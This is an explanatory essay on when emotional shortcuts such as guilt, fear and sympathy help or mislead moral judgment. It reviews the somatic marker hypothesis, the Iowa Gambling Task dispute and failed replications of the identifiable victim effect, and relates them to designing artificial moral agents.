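# When Emotional Heuristics Help or Mislead Moral Judgment, and What This Means for Moral Machines

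## What are emotional heuristics, and why do they matter for moral machines?

An emotional heuristic is a shortcut in which a person takes an emotional reaction as the answer to a question that would take much longer to think through. For example, she feels guilty and concludes that she did wrong, or a practice disgusts her and she concludes that it is immoral. People rely on such shortcuts all day, mostly with good results, but the errors tend to fall into patterns. These heuristics also matter to engineers and philosophers who want to build machines that take moral considerations into account, because a machine need not have emotions and its designers must decide whether to give it anything that serves the same purpose.

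Suppose a woman promises to collect a friend from hospital after an operation, but goes to a film and forgets. That evening she feels guilty, decides without further thought that she has let him down, and rings to apologise. Her guilt quickly led her to the right conclusion. Now suppose she sets out in good time, but an accident closes the road, her phone has no signal, and her friend waits two hours in the cold. She may well feel just as guilty and draw the same conclusion, although she did nothing wrong. Her guilt responds to her friend's disappointment and her part in it, which usually accompany wrongdoing but didn't in this case.

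### Substitution and the heuristics model

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a heuristic as a kind of substitution, and the philosopher Szigeti builds his account of emotion on their description in *No Need to Get Emotional?* (2013). A person who wants to know whether something has a property that is hard to assess (the target attribute) assesses an easier property instead (the heuristic attribute) and treats the result as the answer. For example, many people judge the danger of flying by how easily plane crashes come to mind, and they overestimate the risk because newspapers report every crash. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic, and it can work without any emotion.

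A shortcut of this kind is useful only if the easy property tends to occur with the hard one. *Why Is the Affect Heuristic Significant?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, includes this condition in the definition: within a limited but useful range of situations, someone can track the inaccessible attribute by computing the accessible one. Tracking an attribute means having a process that runs differently, and not by accident, when the attribute is present. Someone who rejects meat because its smell disgusts her is tracking poison, even though she has computed nothing about toxins.

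In 2012, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann tested a shortcut based on memory, called availability, against one based on affect, the general name for emotions, moods and simple feelings of good or bad. They asked people to compare causes of death by how many people each kills in a year, how high the risk of dying from it is, and how much money should be spent to prevent one death from it. Answers based on availability should track the number of cases people recalled from their own social circle, while answers based on affect should track their dread of each cause. Recalled cases predicted the answers about yearly deaths substantially better than dread did, but dread did at least as well for perceived risk and spending. This is weaker than the hypothesis that affect would dominate those two judgments, but people do seem to rely more on feeling for them than for estimating the number of deaths.

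Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman proposed a moral version of the affect heuristic in 2010: if thinking about an act makes you feel bad, judge that it is wrong. Szigeti's model is more specific, treating particular emotions (fear, anger, guilt, blame, indignation) as heuristics of value, each used for a different question. For example, a person who feels guilty about an action quickly and effortlessly concludes that she must have done wrong, because consulting the feeling is easier than systematically weighing everything. Outrage works similarly when people choose a punishment in proportion to how outrageous the act seems.

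Szigeti expects guilt to be most reliable in the situations it evolved for, where one person or a few commit a single brief, visible act against a nearby victim. The further a case is from this pattern, the less guilt Szigeti expects people to feel, whatever they did. Someone whose driving adds a little to a city's pollution has no identifiable victim and thousands of fellow contributors, and usually feels no guilt. On this account, the error is systematic because it comes from the gap between the cue and what the cue stands in for. The account is plausible, but Szigeti supports it with evolutionary reasoning and philosophical work on complicity, and reports no experiment that measured guilt as the number of contributors rose.

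One objection is that guilt often comes after the judgment, as when I decide that I behaved badly and then feel bad about it. Szigeti doubts that this is the usual order, but he thinks the model holds even if it is, because the feeling can then support a judgment already made. In *The heuristics theory of emotions and moderate rationalism* (2022), he borrows a story from the philosopher Peter Goldie, who knew that ice was dangerous but began to fear it only after slipping on it. Szigeti interprets the new fear as added support for the old belief.

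The philosopher Michael Brady denies that a feeling can add support in this way. He thinks fear works as an alarm. When a noise downstairs frightens us at night, we listen for evidence, and it is this evidence, rather than the fear, that supports the judgment that we are in danger. A bull's horns and rapid approach are reasons both to fear it and to judge it dangerous, so anyone who treats the fear as a further reason counts the same evidence twice. Szigeti replies that fear responds to whether something is fearsome, which is a different property from being dangerous. A large hairy spider, for example, can be fearsome but harmless. Since most fearsome things are dangerous, fear is still evidence of danger, much as a friend's warning would be.

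The spider example shows that one of the two properties can be present without the other, but not that the fear is independent evidence. Brady seems to be right that fear of the horns adds very little once a person has taken full account of them. The feeling is useful when it responds to something she has not yet noticed or could not put into words, such as a hint of insincerity in a colleague's apology.

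### What an emotion can do to a judgment

Szigeti also describes a case in which an emotion pushes people towards other shortcuts instead of serving as the shortcut itself. A frightened person senses urgency, stops reflecting and falls back on quick methods. Fear may also make earlier frightening events easier to recall, which leads the availability heuristic to exaggerate the danger even more. The fear then causes the mistake even though nobody reasons "I am afraid, so it must be dangerous".

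An emotion can act as a cue for a judgment and also change the method a person uses to reach it, and telling these effects apart takes some care. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore concluded that people can use their affective states as information. They studied moods, but Szigeti extends the conclusion to emotions because he sees no reason not to. The distinction between cueing a judgment and changing the method matters for machine design. If guilt is a cue, a machine without guilt needs another source for the information guilt carries. If fear merely switches a person from slow methods to fast ones, a clock could trigger the same switch in a machine.

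The source of an emotion also matters. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral affect, which is part of how a person represents the thing she is judging, from incidental affect, which is unrelated to it. A tenant's anger at a landlord who has kept her deposit without cause is integral to her judgment of the landlord. If she is still angry that afternoon and judges a colleague harshly for a late report, her anger is incidental to that judgment. Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds separately, and the paper notes that little is known about their combined effects.

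Whether an emotion is integral or incidental doesn't determine whether it leads to the right judgment. The guilt in the closed-road example was entirely about the matter at hand and still led to the wrong answer. An incidental emotion can lead to the right answer, but only by luck, because it carries no information about the case.

How an emotion affects moral judgment also depends on its strength. In bias, the emotion shifts the verdict while deliberation carries on. In flooding, the emotion is so strong that it crowds out attention to other considerations and disrupts deliberation. An angry manager is biased if he reads an employee's whole disciplinary file but marks the employee down more than the facts warrant. He is flooded if he is too furious to read past the first page. A second look at the file may correct the bias, but a flooded manager has to calm down before he can take one.

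### What counts as a failure

Emotions can't be called good or bad for judgment in general. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015) reviewed 35 years of research and describe emotions as sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial drivers of decisions. Volz and Hertwig (2016) go further and argue that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, because it depends on how well their influence fits the environment. Judging that fit requires a standard. The risk of an air crash can be looked up in accident statistics, but no comparable data exist for right and wrong, and people who call an emotional reaction dysfunctional may have any of three standards in mind.

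They may mean that the reaction defeats the agent's own aims. Suppose a man resolves to give his money where it will save the most lives, then sends it all to the one child whose photograph moved him. He has failed by his own standard, and we can say so without settling any ethical question. But this test takes the agent's aims as given. A torturer who holds back out of pity has also failed by his own standard, though most people would be glad he felt pity.

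Or they may mean that something irrelevant influenced the judgment. This is clear when a magistrate passes a harsher sentence because he quarrelled with his brother at breakfast, but other cases are harder to decide. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* recounts a 2008 argument by the psychologist Joshua Greene against deontological intuitions, which forbid certain acts even when the acts would do more good than harm. Greene argued that these intuitions come from an emotional response to harm that is "up-close and personal", and that closeness is a contingent, nonmoral feature of our evolutionary history. Philosophers dispute the conclusion. Brain scans and reaction times may show that closeness affects people's judgments, but whether it should is a moral question, and someone who thinks that killing with one's own hands is worse than diverting a threat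 will not accept that the emotion was a response to something irrelevant.

The most contested standard is a moral theory. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Their critics object that consequentialism would permit punishing an innocent man to stop a riot, which nearly everyone finds monstrous. Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors point out that the heuristic model lets consequentialists reply that the target attribute is having the best consequences, and that the sense that the act is monstrous is a substituted cue that misleads in an unusual case. But this reply assumes the theory it defends. A critic can equally say that justice is the target and good consequences are the proxy. An experiment can show that a reaction defeated someone's aims or that a bad mood produced it, but not that the reaction violated the true moral theory, so a claim of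 moral error based on a theory is only as strong as the case for that theory.

### The question for machines

The Greek and Roman Stoics wanted moral reasoning to be free of passion, and Szigeti calls the extreme rationalist view that emotions are only a source of bias and prejudice "Stoic". David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held nearly the opposite view, that the final verdict on a person's character probably rests on "some internal sense or feeling, which nature has made universal in the whole species". Philosophers still dispute whether that makes emotion the final authority on value, and *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* defends a related view against Szigeti and Brady. But Hume also saw, as Mackenzie (2010) points out in *Emotions, reflection and moral agency*, that we sympathise more with people who are close to us or like us, so general principles have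 to correct our sentiments.

Wendell Wallach, who worked on bioethics at Yale University, extended the debate to computers. Wallach (2007) observed that a computer lacks the bodily emotions that leave people open to "emotional highjackings or emotional prejudices", which is roughly the distinction between flooding and bias. He then asked whether giving a machine feelings, empathy and a bodily sense of pain would take away some of its advantages as a computer. Under the heading "Emotional Heuristics", he also raised the possibility that the human capacity to reason was built on the emotional system. On this view, before any reasoning begins, constant small likes and dislikes settle what a person thinks it appropriate to consider. If so, a machine without them would need some other way of selecting what to consider.

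Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, discussed both sides at more length. He argued that much of social morality exists to make up for emotions and selfish drives, so an agent without them, and with more information and options in view than any human, might in principle be a perfect moral reasoner. But he also noted that, although feelings can narrow a person's view, people use rules of thumb and affective heuristics to cut through endless computations and decide in time, and that they outdo computers at framing a problem and working with incomplete information. Wallach expected the balance to depend on the job. A financial system could calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, while a robot that looks after people at home would have to read their emotional states. He left open whether any machine would need to have emotions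 as well as read them. Two years later, his paper *The Challenge of Moral Machines* listed how to reconcile the Stoics with Hume among the field's open questions.

The systems he had in mind are artificial moral agents, a term the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues coined in 2000 for computer systems and robots that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. The definition does not require consciousness or responsibility. Wallach distinguishes operational morality, where the designers foresee every situation and program the response, from functional morality, where the system itself has to assess a moral problem that nobody foresaw. Emotional heuristics are relevant to functional morality because a shortcut is useful when no one has worked out the answer beforehand.

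*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the ways of building such an agent into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer starts from an explicit ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and makes it govern the system's choices. Wallach and Allen's later book, *Moral Machines*, concludes that this cannot work for real-time decisions. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought this too pessimistic and cited two computer scientists, Pereira and Saptawijaya, who had programmed the principle of double effect (roughly, that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means) to handle dilemmas about runaway trolleys. Their program could also give reasons that people can follow, but it handled only one narrow class of cases, and the difficulty Wallach and Allen had in mind was handling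 a broad range of them.

In a bottom-up design, the system learns what is acceptable from experience, rewards or simulated evolution, without rules written in advance. Marcello Guarini, for instance, trained a simple neural network to classify one-line cases such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. Wallach describes the results as mixed and thinks the network would probably also need explicit principles, both for accuracy and to explain its verdicts.

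Combining the two gives a hybrid, and Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, explains why a moral agent might need one. No agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so it must already be disposed to react acceptably. It must also be able to evaluate those reactions from the top down. For Allen, emotions are part of that evaluation. Pride, regret or shame can strengthen or weaken a disposition, and so can a reasoned decision to live up to a principle. Emotion has a different role here from guilt in Szigeti's example, because regret that comes too late to guide the act that caused it may still change what the agent does next time. Wallach and colleagues later tried to combine quick reactions and slower evaluation in LIDA, a software model of human cognition.

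The reviewer of *Moral Machines* questioned whether machines should copy human morality. Dogs can follow some rules despite some temptations, while their owners remain responsible for them. He thought experience with such lesser moral agents would be more useful for the foreseeable future than the full human model. He also took up a point from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who designs constraints for military robots. A soldier who threatens or kills a non-combatant may claim self-defence, but a robot cannot, because it is expendable. Its designers therefore have good reason to leave out the human emotion of fear for oneself.

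## What do emotions contribute to ordinary moral decisions?

Most moral decisions are small and quick. A teacher packing up after a lesson feels uneasy when she sees some pupils laughing at a boy, who laughs along. She stays behind to talk to him. Her unease draws her attention to the boy, rules out most of the other things she could do, and keeps her in the room when she wants to go home. The economist Robert Frank described how emotions can also commit people to keeping a promise or punishing a wrong after doing so has stopped being in their interest.

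### Attention

A teacher can't attend to everything in a classroom, and the morally important part isn't marked as such. Psychologists have suggested that people use their feelings to identify what matters, and that they find it hard to assess the importance of information that evokes no feeling, as Szigeti reports in *No Need to Get Emotional?*. A teacher who felt no unease at her students' laughter, for example, might mistake it for high spirits.

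The teacher's unease may also persist after she has told herself that the boys are only playing. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgment. This has an obvious drawback, since people can remain afraid of flying even after reading the accident statistics. But Jones (2012) points out in *Response to Nancy Daukas* that emotions could not correct a poor judgment if they always agreed with it. She regards emotions as a second system of evaluation, only partly integrated with reflection, whose responses may be evidence that judgment has overlooked something. The teacher might, however, be uneasy for a bad reason, such as a dislike of one boy's accent.

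People can also overlook problems that evoke little feeling. Szigeti's example is smoking, whose dangers build up so slowly that they evoke little fear, and people find it hard to take them into account. The same teacher may not notice a girl who falls a little further behind each month and never makes a scene.

### Why nobody can think everything through

Once the teacher notices the boy, she has to decide what to do. She could talk to him, talk to the others, ring his parents, tell the head teacher, rearrange the seats or wait. Suppose she has six options at each of five steps, and the pupils might react to each option in three ways. That makes 18 possibilities per step and nearly 1.9 million sequences over five steps. Thinking faster would help only a little, since every further step multiplies the number of sequences by 18.

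She also doesn't know what the boys said before she looked up, and she can't work it out by thinking. She could ask around, but the boy is about to go home. Even with perfect information, she would face the shortage of time that Allen describes in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*.

She also can't use deliberation to settle how long to deliberate, because that question has its own consequences to work out. Philosophers know part of this difficulty as the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can pick out the relevant facts without first checking every fact for relevance. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, credits the philosopher Ronald de Sousa with the idea that emotion is one of nature's ways of dealing with this problem.

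So someone who tried to think everything through would either never decide or stop at an arbitrary point. Everyone therefore needs some way to cut deliberation short, but it doesn't follow that it has to be emotional. A school rule that teachers must report suspected bullying would also narrow the options, and so would habit. Emotions have the advantage that they can respond to situations that no rule covers. People do rely on emotion more when they are in a hurry, according to studies that Szigeti cites.

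The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought that a patient known as EVR had lost this kind of help. EVR was a successful accountant until the age of 35, when surgeons treating a brain tumour removed tissue from both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region above the eye sockets that links emotion to choice. He still scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory. But he could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans, menus and management, and he refused to part with six broken fans. He also ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. Colombetti points out that being unable to stop deliberating is a different problem from acting without looking ahead, and a theory of what EVR had lost has to explain both.

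### Motivation

The teacher might conclude that she ought to talk to the boy and still go home. Emotions help people follow through on such conclusions because they usually include a readiness to act. Fear prepares a person to get away, and pity prepares her to help.

EVR seems to have had this kind of gap. When researchers gave him social and moral problems, he answered much as healthy people do, yet he ran his own life badly. Colombetti suggests that such patients may work out what someone ought to do but lack the drive to apply it to themselves. Nobody had tested this idea when she proposed it, and it can't fully explain the effects of vmPFC damage, because patients with such damage also judge some moral dilemmas unusually.

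An emotion can even lead someone to do the right thing against his own moral judgment. Szigeti mentions Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but finds that he can't. Huck acted better out of sympathy than he would have by following the principles he had learned from a slave-owning society. But this depended on which emotion he felt, since a boy who felt contempt for Jim would have turned him in just as easily.

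### Commitment

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Frank discusses situations in which people do worse because they are free to do whatever suits them at the time. Suppose a woman going abroad for a year wants to pay a neighbour to look after her mother's jewellery. If a ring went missing, she could never prove who took it. A neighbour who cared only about his own gain would steal a ring, so if she thinks he is like that, she won't hire him and he loses the fee. He can't solve this by promising to be honest, since a thief would promise the same. But if guilt would make stealing from her unattractive to him even when nobody would find out, and she can tell that it would, she can trust him and both are better off.

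Anger can do the same for retaliation. Suppose a builder keeps a £300 deposit without doing any work, and suing him would cost the customer £500. A customer who considers only the money will let it go, and a builder who knows this can safely keep the deposit. But builders will probably do the work for a customer who is known to sue when he is angry. If he ever does sue, he ends up £200 worse off than if he had let it go, even if he wins back the deposit.

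Both cases depend on other people being able to recognise the disposition. Frank thought they often can, partly from reputation and partly from signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. If cheats could copy these signs perfectly, an honest person would gain nothing from them.

Frank's argument explains why guilt and anger might benefit people, but it isn't evidence that this is why people have them. Allen observes that people often trust strangers without consciously reasoning about it, and that this usually turns out all right. This fits Frank's account, but social norms might explain it too. Commitment can also do harm, since the anger that deters a dishonest builder can keep a blood feud going long after it has stopped benefiting either family.

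### The somatic marker hypothesis

Frank's argument doesn't explain how the brain uses an emotion in an ordinary choice. Damasio proposed a mechanism in the early 1990s, the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily), and made it famous in his book *Descartes' Error*. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes the mechanism in detail, and a single case can illustrate it.

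Suppose an employee once let a colleague take the blame for his mistake, and felt sick when their manager reprimanded her. He learns to associate that kind of act with that bodily state. Years later he makes another mistake and thinks of blaming a trainee. As he pictures doing it, his vmPFC reactivates the old state. His stomach may actually tighten, which Damasio calls the body loop, or his brain may represent the change without waiting for it to happen, which he calls the as-if loop. Either way, the state marks the option as bad. Damasio compares a negative marker to an alarm bell. The employee drops the idea and weighs only the remaining options, such as telling his manager at once or fixing the mistake first. A positive marker would have drawn him towards an option and helped him keep it in mind.

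Whether or not the employee is aware of the marker, he still has to reason, but about fewer options. Damasio thought that people who relied on calculation alone would take far too long to decide, or would get lost and never reach a decision.

Colombetti distinguishes two somatic marker hypotheses, and evidence for one need not support the other. In the first, markers are preferences that people need in order to choose at all, so someone without them would dither, as EVR did over restaurants. In the second, markers provide foresight, so someone without them would act rashly, as EVR did with his savings.

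### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the hypothesis with a card game. The player gets $2,000 in play money and tries to win as much as possible by drawing cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know the payoffs, or that the game ends after 100 cards. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

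| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose players money over time. In the first study, published in 1994, the 44 healthy people favoured these decks at first, then moved to C and D. Six patients with damage that included the vmPFC kept drawing mostly from A and B.

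Two years later the group also measured arousal by tracking skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Conductance rose in both patients and healthy players after they won or lost. With experience, the healthy players' conductance also began to rise before they drew a card, and it rose more when they were about to draw from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

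The next study, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), looked at whether the response came before conscious knowledge. The experimenters paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they knew and felt about it. They reported that the healthy players reacted to the bad decks, and began to avoid them, before they could say which decks were bad. About 30% of the healthy players never worked out the game but played normally, while half of the patients worked it out and still played badly. The experimenters concluded that people can choose well without conscious knowledge of the situation, and that such knowledge alone is not enough to choose well.

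None of these studies involved a moral choice, so they are relevant to morality only if moral decisions use the same brain circuits as other decisions. In *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions*, Plebe (2014) assumes they do, based on brain imaging and theoretical work.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, objected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague, because a player asked what is going on in the game may have a fair idea which deck is best and not mention it. They ran the game with 40 undergraduates. Half answered the original questions, and the other half rated each deck, named the one they would choose if they could draw from only one, and estimated what each deck won and lost. At every pause from the 20th card onwards, most of this second group could name one of the two decks that had given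 them the best results so far, and they named those decks more reliably than they drew from them. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice.

This removes the main reason for thinking that unconscious feelings guided the players. It also suggests that the skin responses may instead have occurred because players were aroused by what they already knew about the deck they were reaching for. But Maia and McClelland acknowledge they haven't shown that conscious knowledge guided anyone, since a player can give a good reason when asked without having used it to choose.

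Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis was about emotional signals, conscious or not, so it did not matter if players knew more than the group had thought. They also argued that the skin responses had begun too early for conscious knowledge to explain them. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that by the 50th card, at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa group had dated the first hunches to about the same point, and Maia and McClelland saw no statistically significant evidence of the skin effect before then. The appeal to conscious signals makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from its rivals, and Dunn and colleagues regard it as a retreat from the group's earlier claims.

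The better evidence for Damasio comes from patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Bechara and colleagues think these patients lacked the emotion that turns knowledge into choice. But they may instead have had trouble unlearning a habit. Deck B pays $100 a card with no loss until the ninth card, so players learn to like it and later have to stop choosing it. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients had simply lacked a warning about bad decks, they should have struggled with this version too. Bechara and colleagues argue that giving up a habit itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. That may be right, but somatic markers would then have a much smaller role than Damasio described.

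The skin responses are also hard to interpret because the bad decks had the largest wins and losses. When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger sums instead, players still preferred the good decks but showed the stronger response before drawing from them. If the response follows the size of the stakes, a player can't use it alone to tell a good deck from a bad one. Damasio's group replied that markers can be positive as well as negative. The group would then need to find another bodily signal that distinguishes the two, and Maia and McClelland note that it had not identified one.

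The game is also a poor test of foresight. Colombetti points out that each card's wins and losses take effect immediately, so a player who cared only about the next card would also give up decks A and B when the losses mounted.

Healthy players don't behave quite as either side assumed. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted the draws from each deck. Decks A and B lose the same amount, but the students who answered the original questions drew from B 27 times on average and from A only 14 times. They drew from B about as often as from D, a good deck. They seem to have liked decks that nearly always won. Neither a bodily warning nor an accurate grasp of the averages would lead us to expect this. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players are shortsighted, which seems too strong, since both groups of students drew most of their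 cards from the good decks (59 and 64 out of 100).

### Whether good choices need bodily feeling

Researchers can test the body's role more directly by studying people whose brains receive less information from it. Dunn and colleagues review several such studies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and heart rate, played the card game better than a healthy comparison group. Patients with spinal cord damage at the neck played as well as healthy people. Reduced bodily feedback was associated with slightly worse play in 20 patients with a different nerve disease, but that result had appeared only as a conference abstract. Healthy people don't always seem to need the bodily responses either. When 96 students played a modified version, only the best third showed stronger skin responses before drawing from bad decks,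 and the middle third learned the game without them.

Defenders can answer that other signals were still reaching the brain, for example from hormones or the facial muscles, or that the as-if loop had taken over. Brain scans of patients with autonomic failure cast some doubt on the second answer, because they showed a loss of grey matter in two regions that help represent the state of the body. Colombetti objects that Damasio allows so many sources of markers that almost no result could count against his theory. Defenders who appeal to the as-if loop also concede that a person doesn't need an actual bodily change when she chooses, because on this account the brain can mark an option by representing a change that never happens. She may still have needed the change when she first learned what to avoid.

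Critics also doubt that the brain would guide action by sending a signal out to the body and reading it back. Damasio describes a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". A later review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats this account as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory that emotional feelings come from the body, and considers the evidence against that theory overwhelming. A signal routed through the body would be slower and noisier than one sent through the vmPFC's direct connections to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions.

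*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* summarises the replies of Damasio's defenders, who think that none of these objections is fatal and can point to brain imaging and drug studies as well as the card game. Dunn and colleagues criticise the card game but find reasonable support for the involvement of the brain regions that Damasio proposed. Damage to the vmPFC blunts emotional reactions and disrupts everyday choices while leaving most of a person's intelligence intact. Together with the evidence that feelings affect which information people treat as important, this is good reason to think that emotion plays a part in how people value options and direct their attention. It doesn't establish that people have to feel something in the body to choose well, and the patients with autonomic failure are a reason to doubt that they do.

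## How far has emotion been shown to bias moral judgment?

People are said to give more to a particular person than to people they know only as a number. This "identifiable victim effect" is among the best-known evidence that emotion distorts moral choices, but larger, later experiments have mostly failed to find it. We would expect the effect if people use their feelings to pick out what matters, because they should then tend to neglect whatever leaves them unmoved. The usual example is "Baby Jessica", a small girl who had fallen down a well in Texas. In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help her, though the thousands of children who die in car accidents attract nothing comparable.

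### Rokia and the statistics

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested the effect with real money. An experimenter paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others gave statistics about food shortages in Africa, including the three million children affected in Malawi. Everyone returned the letter in a sealed envelope, with or without a donation.

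In the first experiment, half of the 121 people also read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Small and her colleagues wanted to know whether the lesson would remove this difference and, if so, whether people would give more to statistical victims or less to a specific one. The table shows the average donations in this experiment and two later ones.

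| Experiment | Condition | Gift for Rokia | Gift for the statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (121 people) | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third (159 people) | One kind of appeal only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Third | Rokia's story with the statistics added | $1.43 | – |
| Fourth (165 people) | After questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth | After arithmetic questions | $1.19 | $1.54 |

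Without the lesson, people gave Rokia more than twice as much as they gave the statistical victims. The lesson closed the gap, but only because people gave Rokia less. Adding the statistics to her story had much the same effect. The second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the lesson's wording had implied that people give too much to single victims. Telling participants instead that people react less strongly to statistics produced the same result.

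In the fourth experiment, people first filled in one of two questionnaires unrelated to charity. Some worked out sums, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds. Others gave one word for what they felt on hearing a word such as "baby". Those who did sums gave Rokia about half as much as the others did, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. Because everyone filled in a questionnaire, the experiment can't directly show whether feeling raised gifts to Rokia or arithmetic lowered them. But people in the third experiment gave her $2.38 without either questionnaire, which suggests that arithmetic lowered the gifts.

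Small and colleagues think there is no correct amount to give, so they claim only that people value lives inconsistently, not that they give too much to Rokia or too little to the others. The lesson made giving more consistent, but it also lowered the total, so the victims received less help. Small and colleagues even suggest that the bias may be a "second best" arrangement, because an appeal about an identified victim may raise money that nobody would otherwise have given.

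Some misdirected help is easier to call a mistake. Loewenstein and Small point out that blood donations rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 although the need for blood had not, and a large surplus was destroyed. The donors presumably wanted their blood to help someone, so they failed by their own standard. Sympathy may have prompted them, but so may a wish to take part or ignorance of how much blood hospitals needed.

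### Later tests of the identifiable victim effect

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments and records it as failed. In that attempt, Maier and colleagues found that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.3%, compared with 6% in the first Rokia experiment.

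The original study's small sample probably explains part of the difference. Each of the four groups had about 30 people, and individual gifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $2. For two groups to differ significantly, their average gifts had to be roughly $1 apart. An experiment like this will usually miss a small effect, and will overestimate its size when it does find one.

Other researchers have varied the appeal and found similar results. A meta-analysis of 41 comparisons made through 2015 found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, so identification accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The correlation was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person, which is still small.

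Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people. In the first, they asked Americans to imagine that a kindergarten wanted money for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Half saw a photograph of one of the children. They said they would give slightly less on average than those who didn't see it ($64 against $73), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because a photograph alone might have too little effect, the second study added a description of Laura, a four-year-old who enjoys kindergarten because it has toys she lacks at home. This didn't raise donations either. The donations in both studies were hypothetical, however, and people may be more generous when they imagine giving than when they give real money.

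Tests with real donations don't support the identifiable victim effect either. In *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the trade journalist Lake (2026) reports on a July 2026 preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues, who looked for findings about giving that other researchers had retested. The effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows its results. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Bekkers and colleagues also found statistical errors that changed whether a result was significant in 13% of the papers they could check, and 70% of these errors favoured the hypothesis of the researchers who made them.

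Replications also commonly fail on this scale outside research on emotion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only 151 of the attempts (55%) produced a significant result in the original pattern. A single positive experiment, even a well-known one, is therefore fairly weak evidence that an effect exists.

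Baby Jessica received $700,000, and people remember her because the appeal succeeded. Most children whose names and photographs appear in appeals never receive anything close to that amount. Her case shows that one victim can attract extraordinary generosity, but not that naming a victim usually makes people more generous.

### Insensitivity to numbers

A second bias concerns how many people need help. If every life counts equally, saving N people is worth N times as much as saving one, but people's responses seem to grow more slowly than that. Small (2010) compares this to perception, where the same change is harder to notice against a larger background. If, for illustration, the value people place on saving N lives rose with the square root of N, saving 100 people would seem only ten times as valuable as saving one, and the hundredth person would add about a twentieth of what the first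 did. Any curve that flattens as N grows would also make later lives add less than earlier ones.

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers in the Rokia experiments, thinks people can feel less as the number of victims grows, which he calls "psychic numbing." On the square-root curve, people would still give more for eight children than for one, but with numbing they might give less.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, seemed to find that concern falls as the number of victims grows. They compared appeals for one sick child with appeals for eight, with and without a picture. The single child with a picture aroused more distress and attracted more money than the eight did. But *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which looked at donations, volunteering and support for policies, found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. That result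 counts against such numbing, but it is still a kind of insensitivity to numbers, because a person who cared equally about each victim would presumably want to do more for a larger group.

But equal donations don't prove that people value one life as much as eight. Someone with $5 who would give all of it to save one child can't give $40 to save eight. Donors may also see giving as doing their share, which need not grow with the size of the disaster. Asking people to choose between helping one child and helping eight avoids both problems, and Moche and colleagues note that people who see the two options side by side typically prefer to help more children. Insensitivity to the number of children seems to depend on seeing only one appeal at a time.

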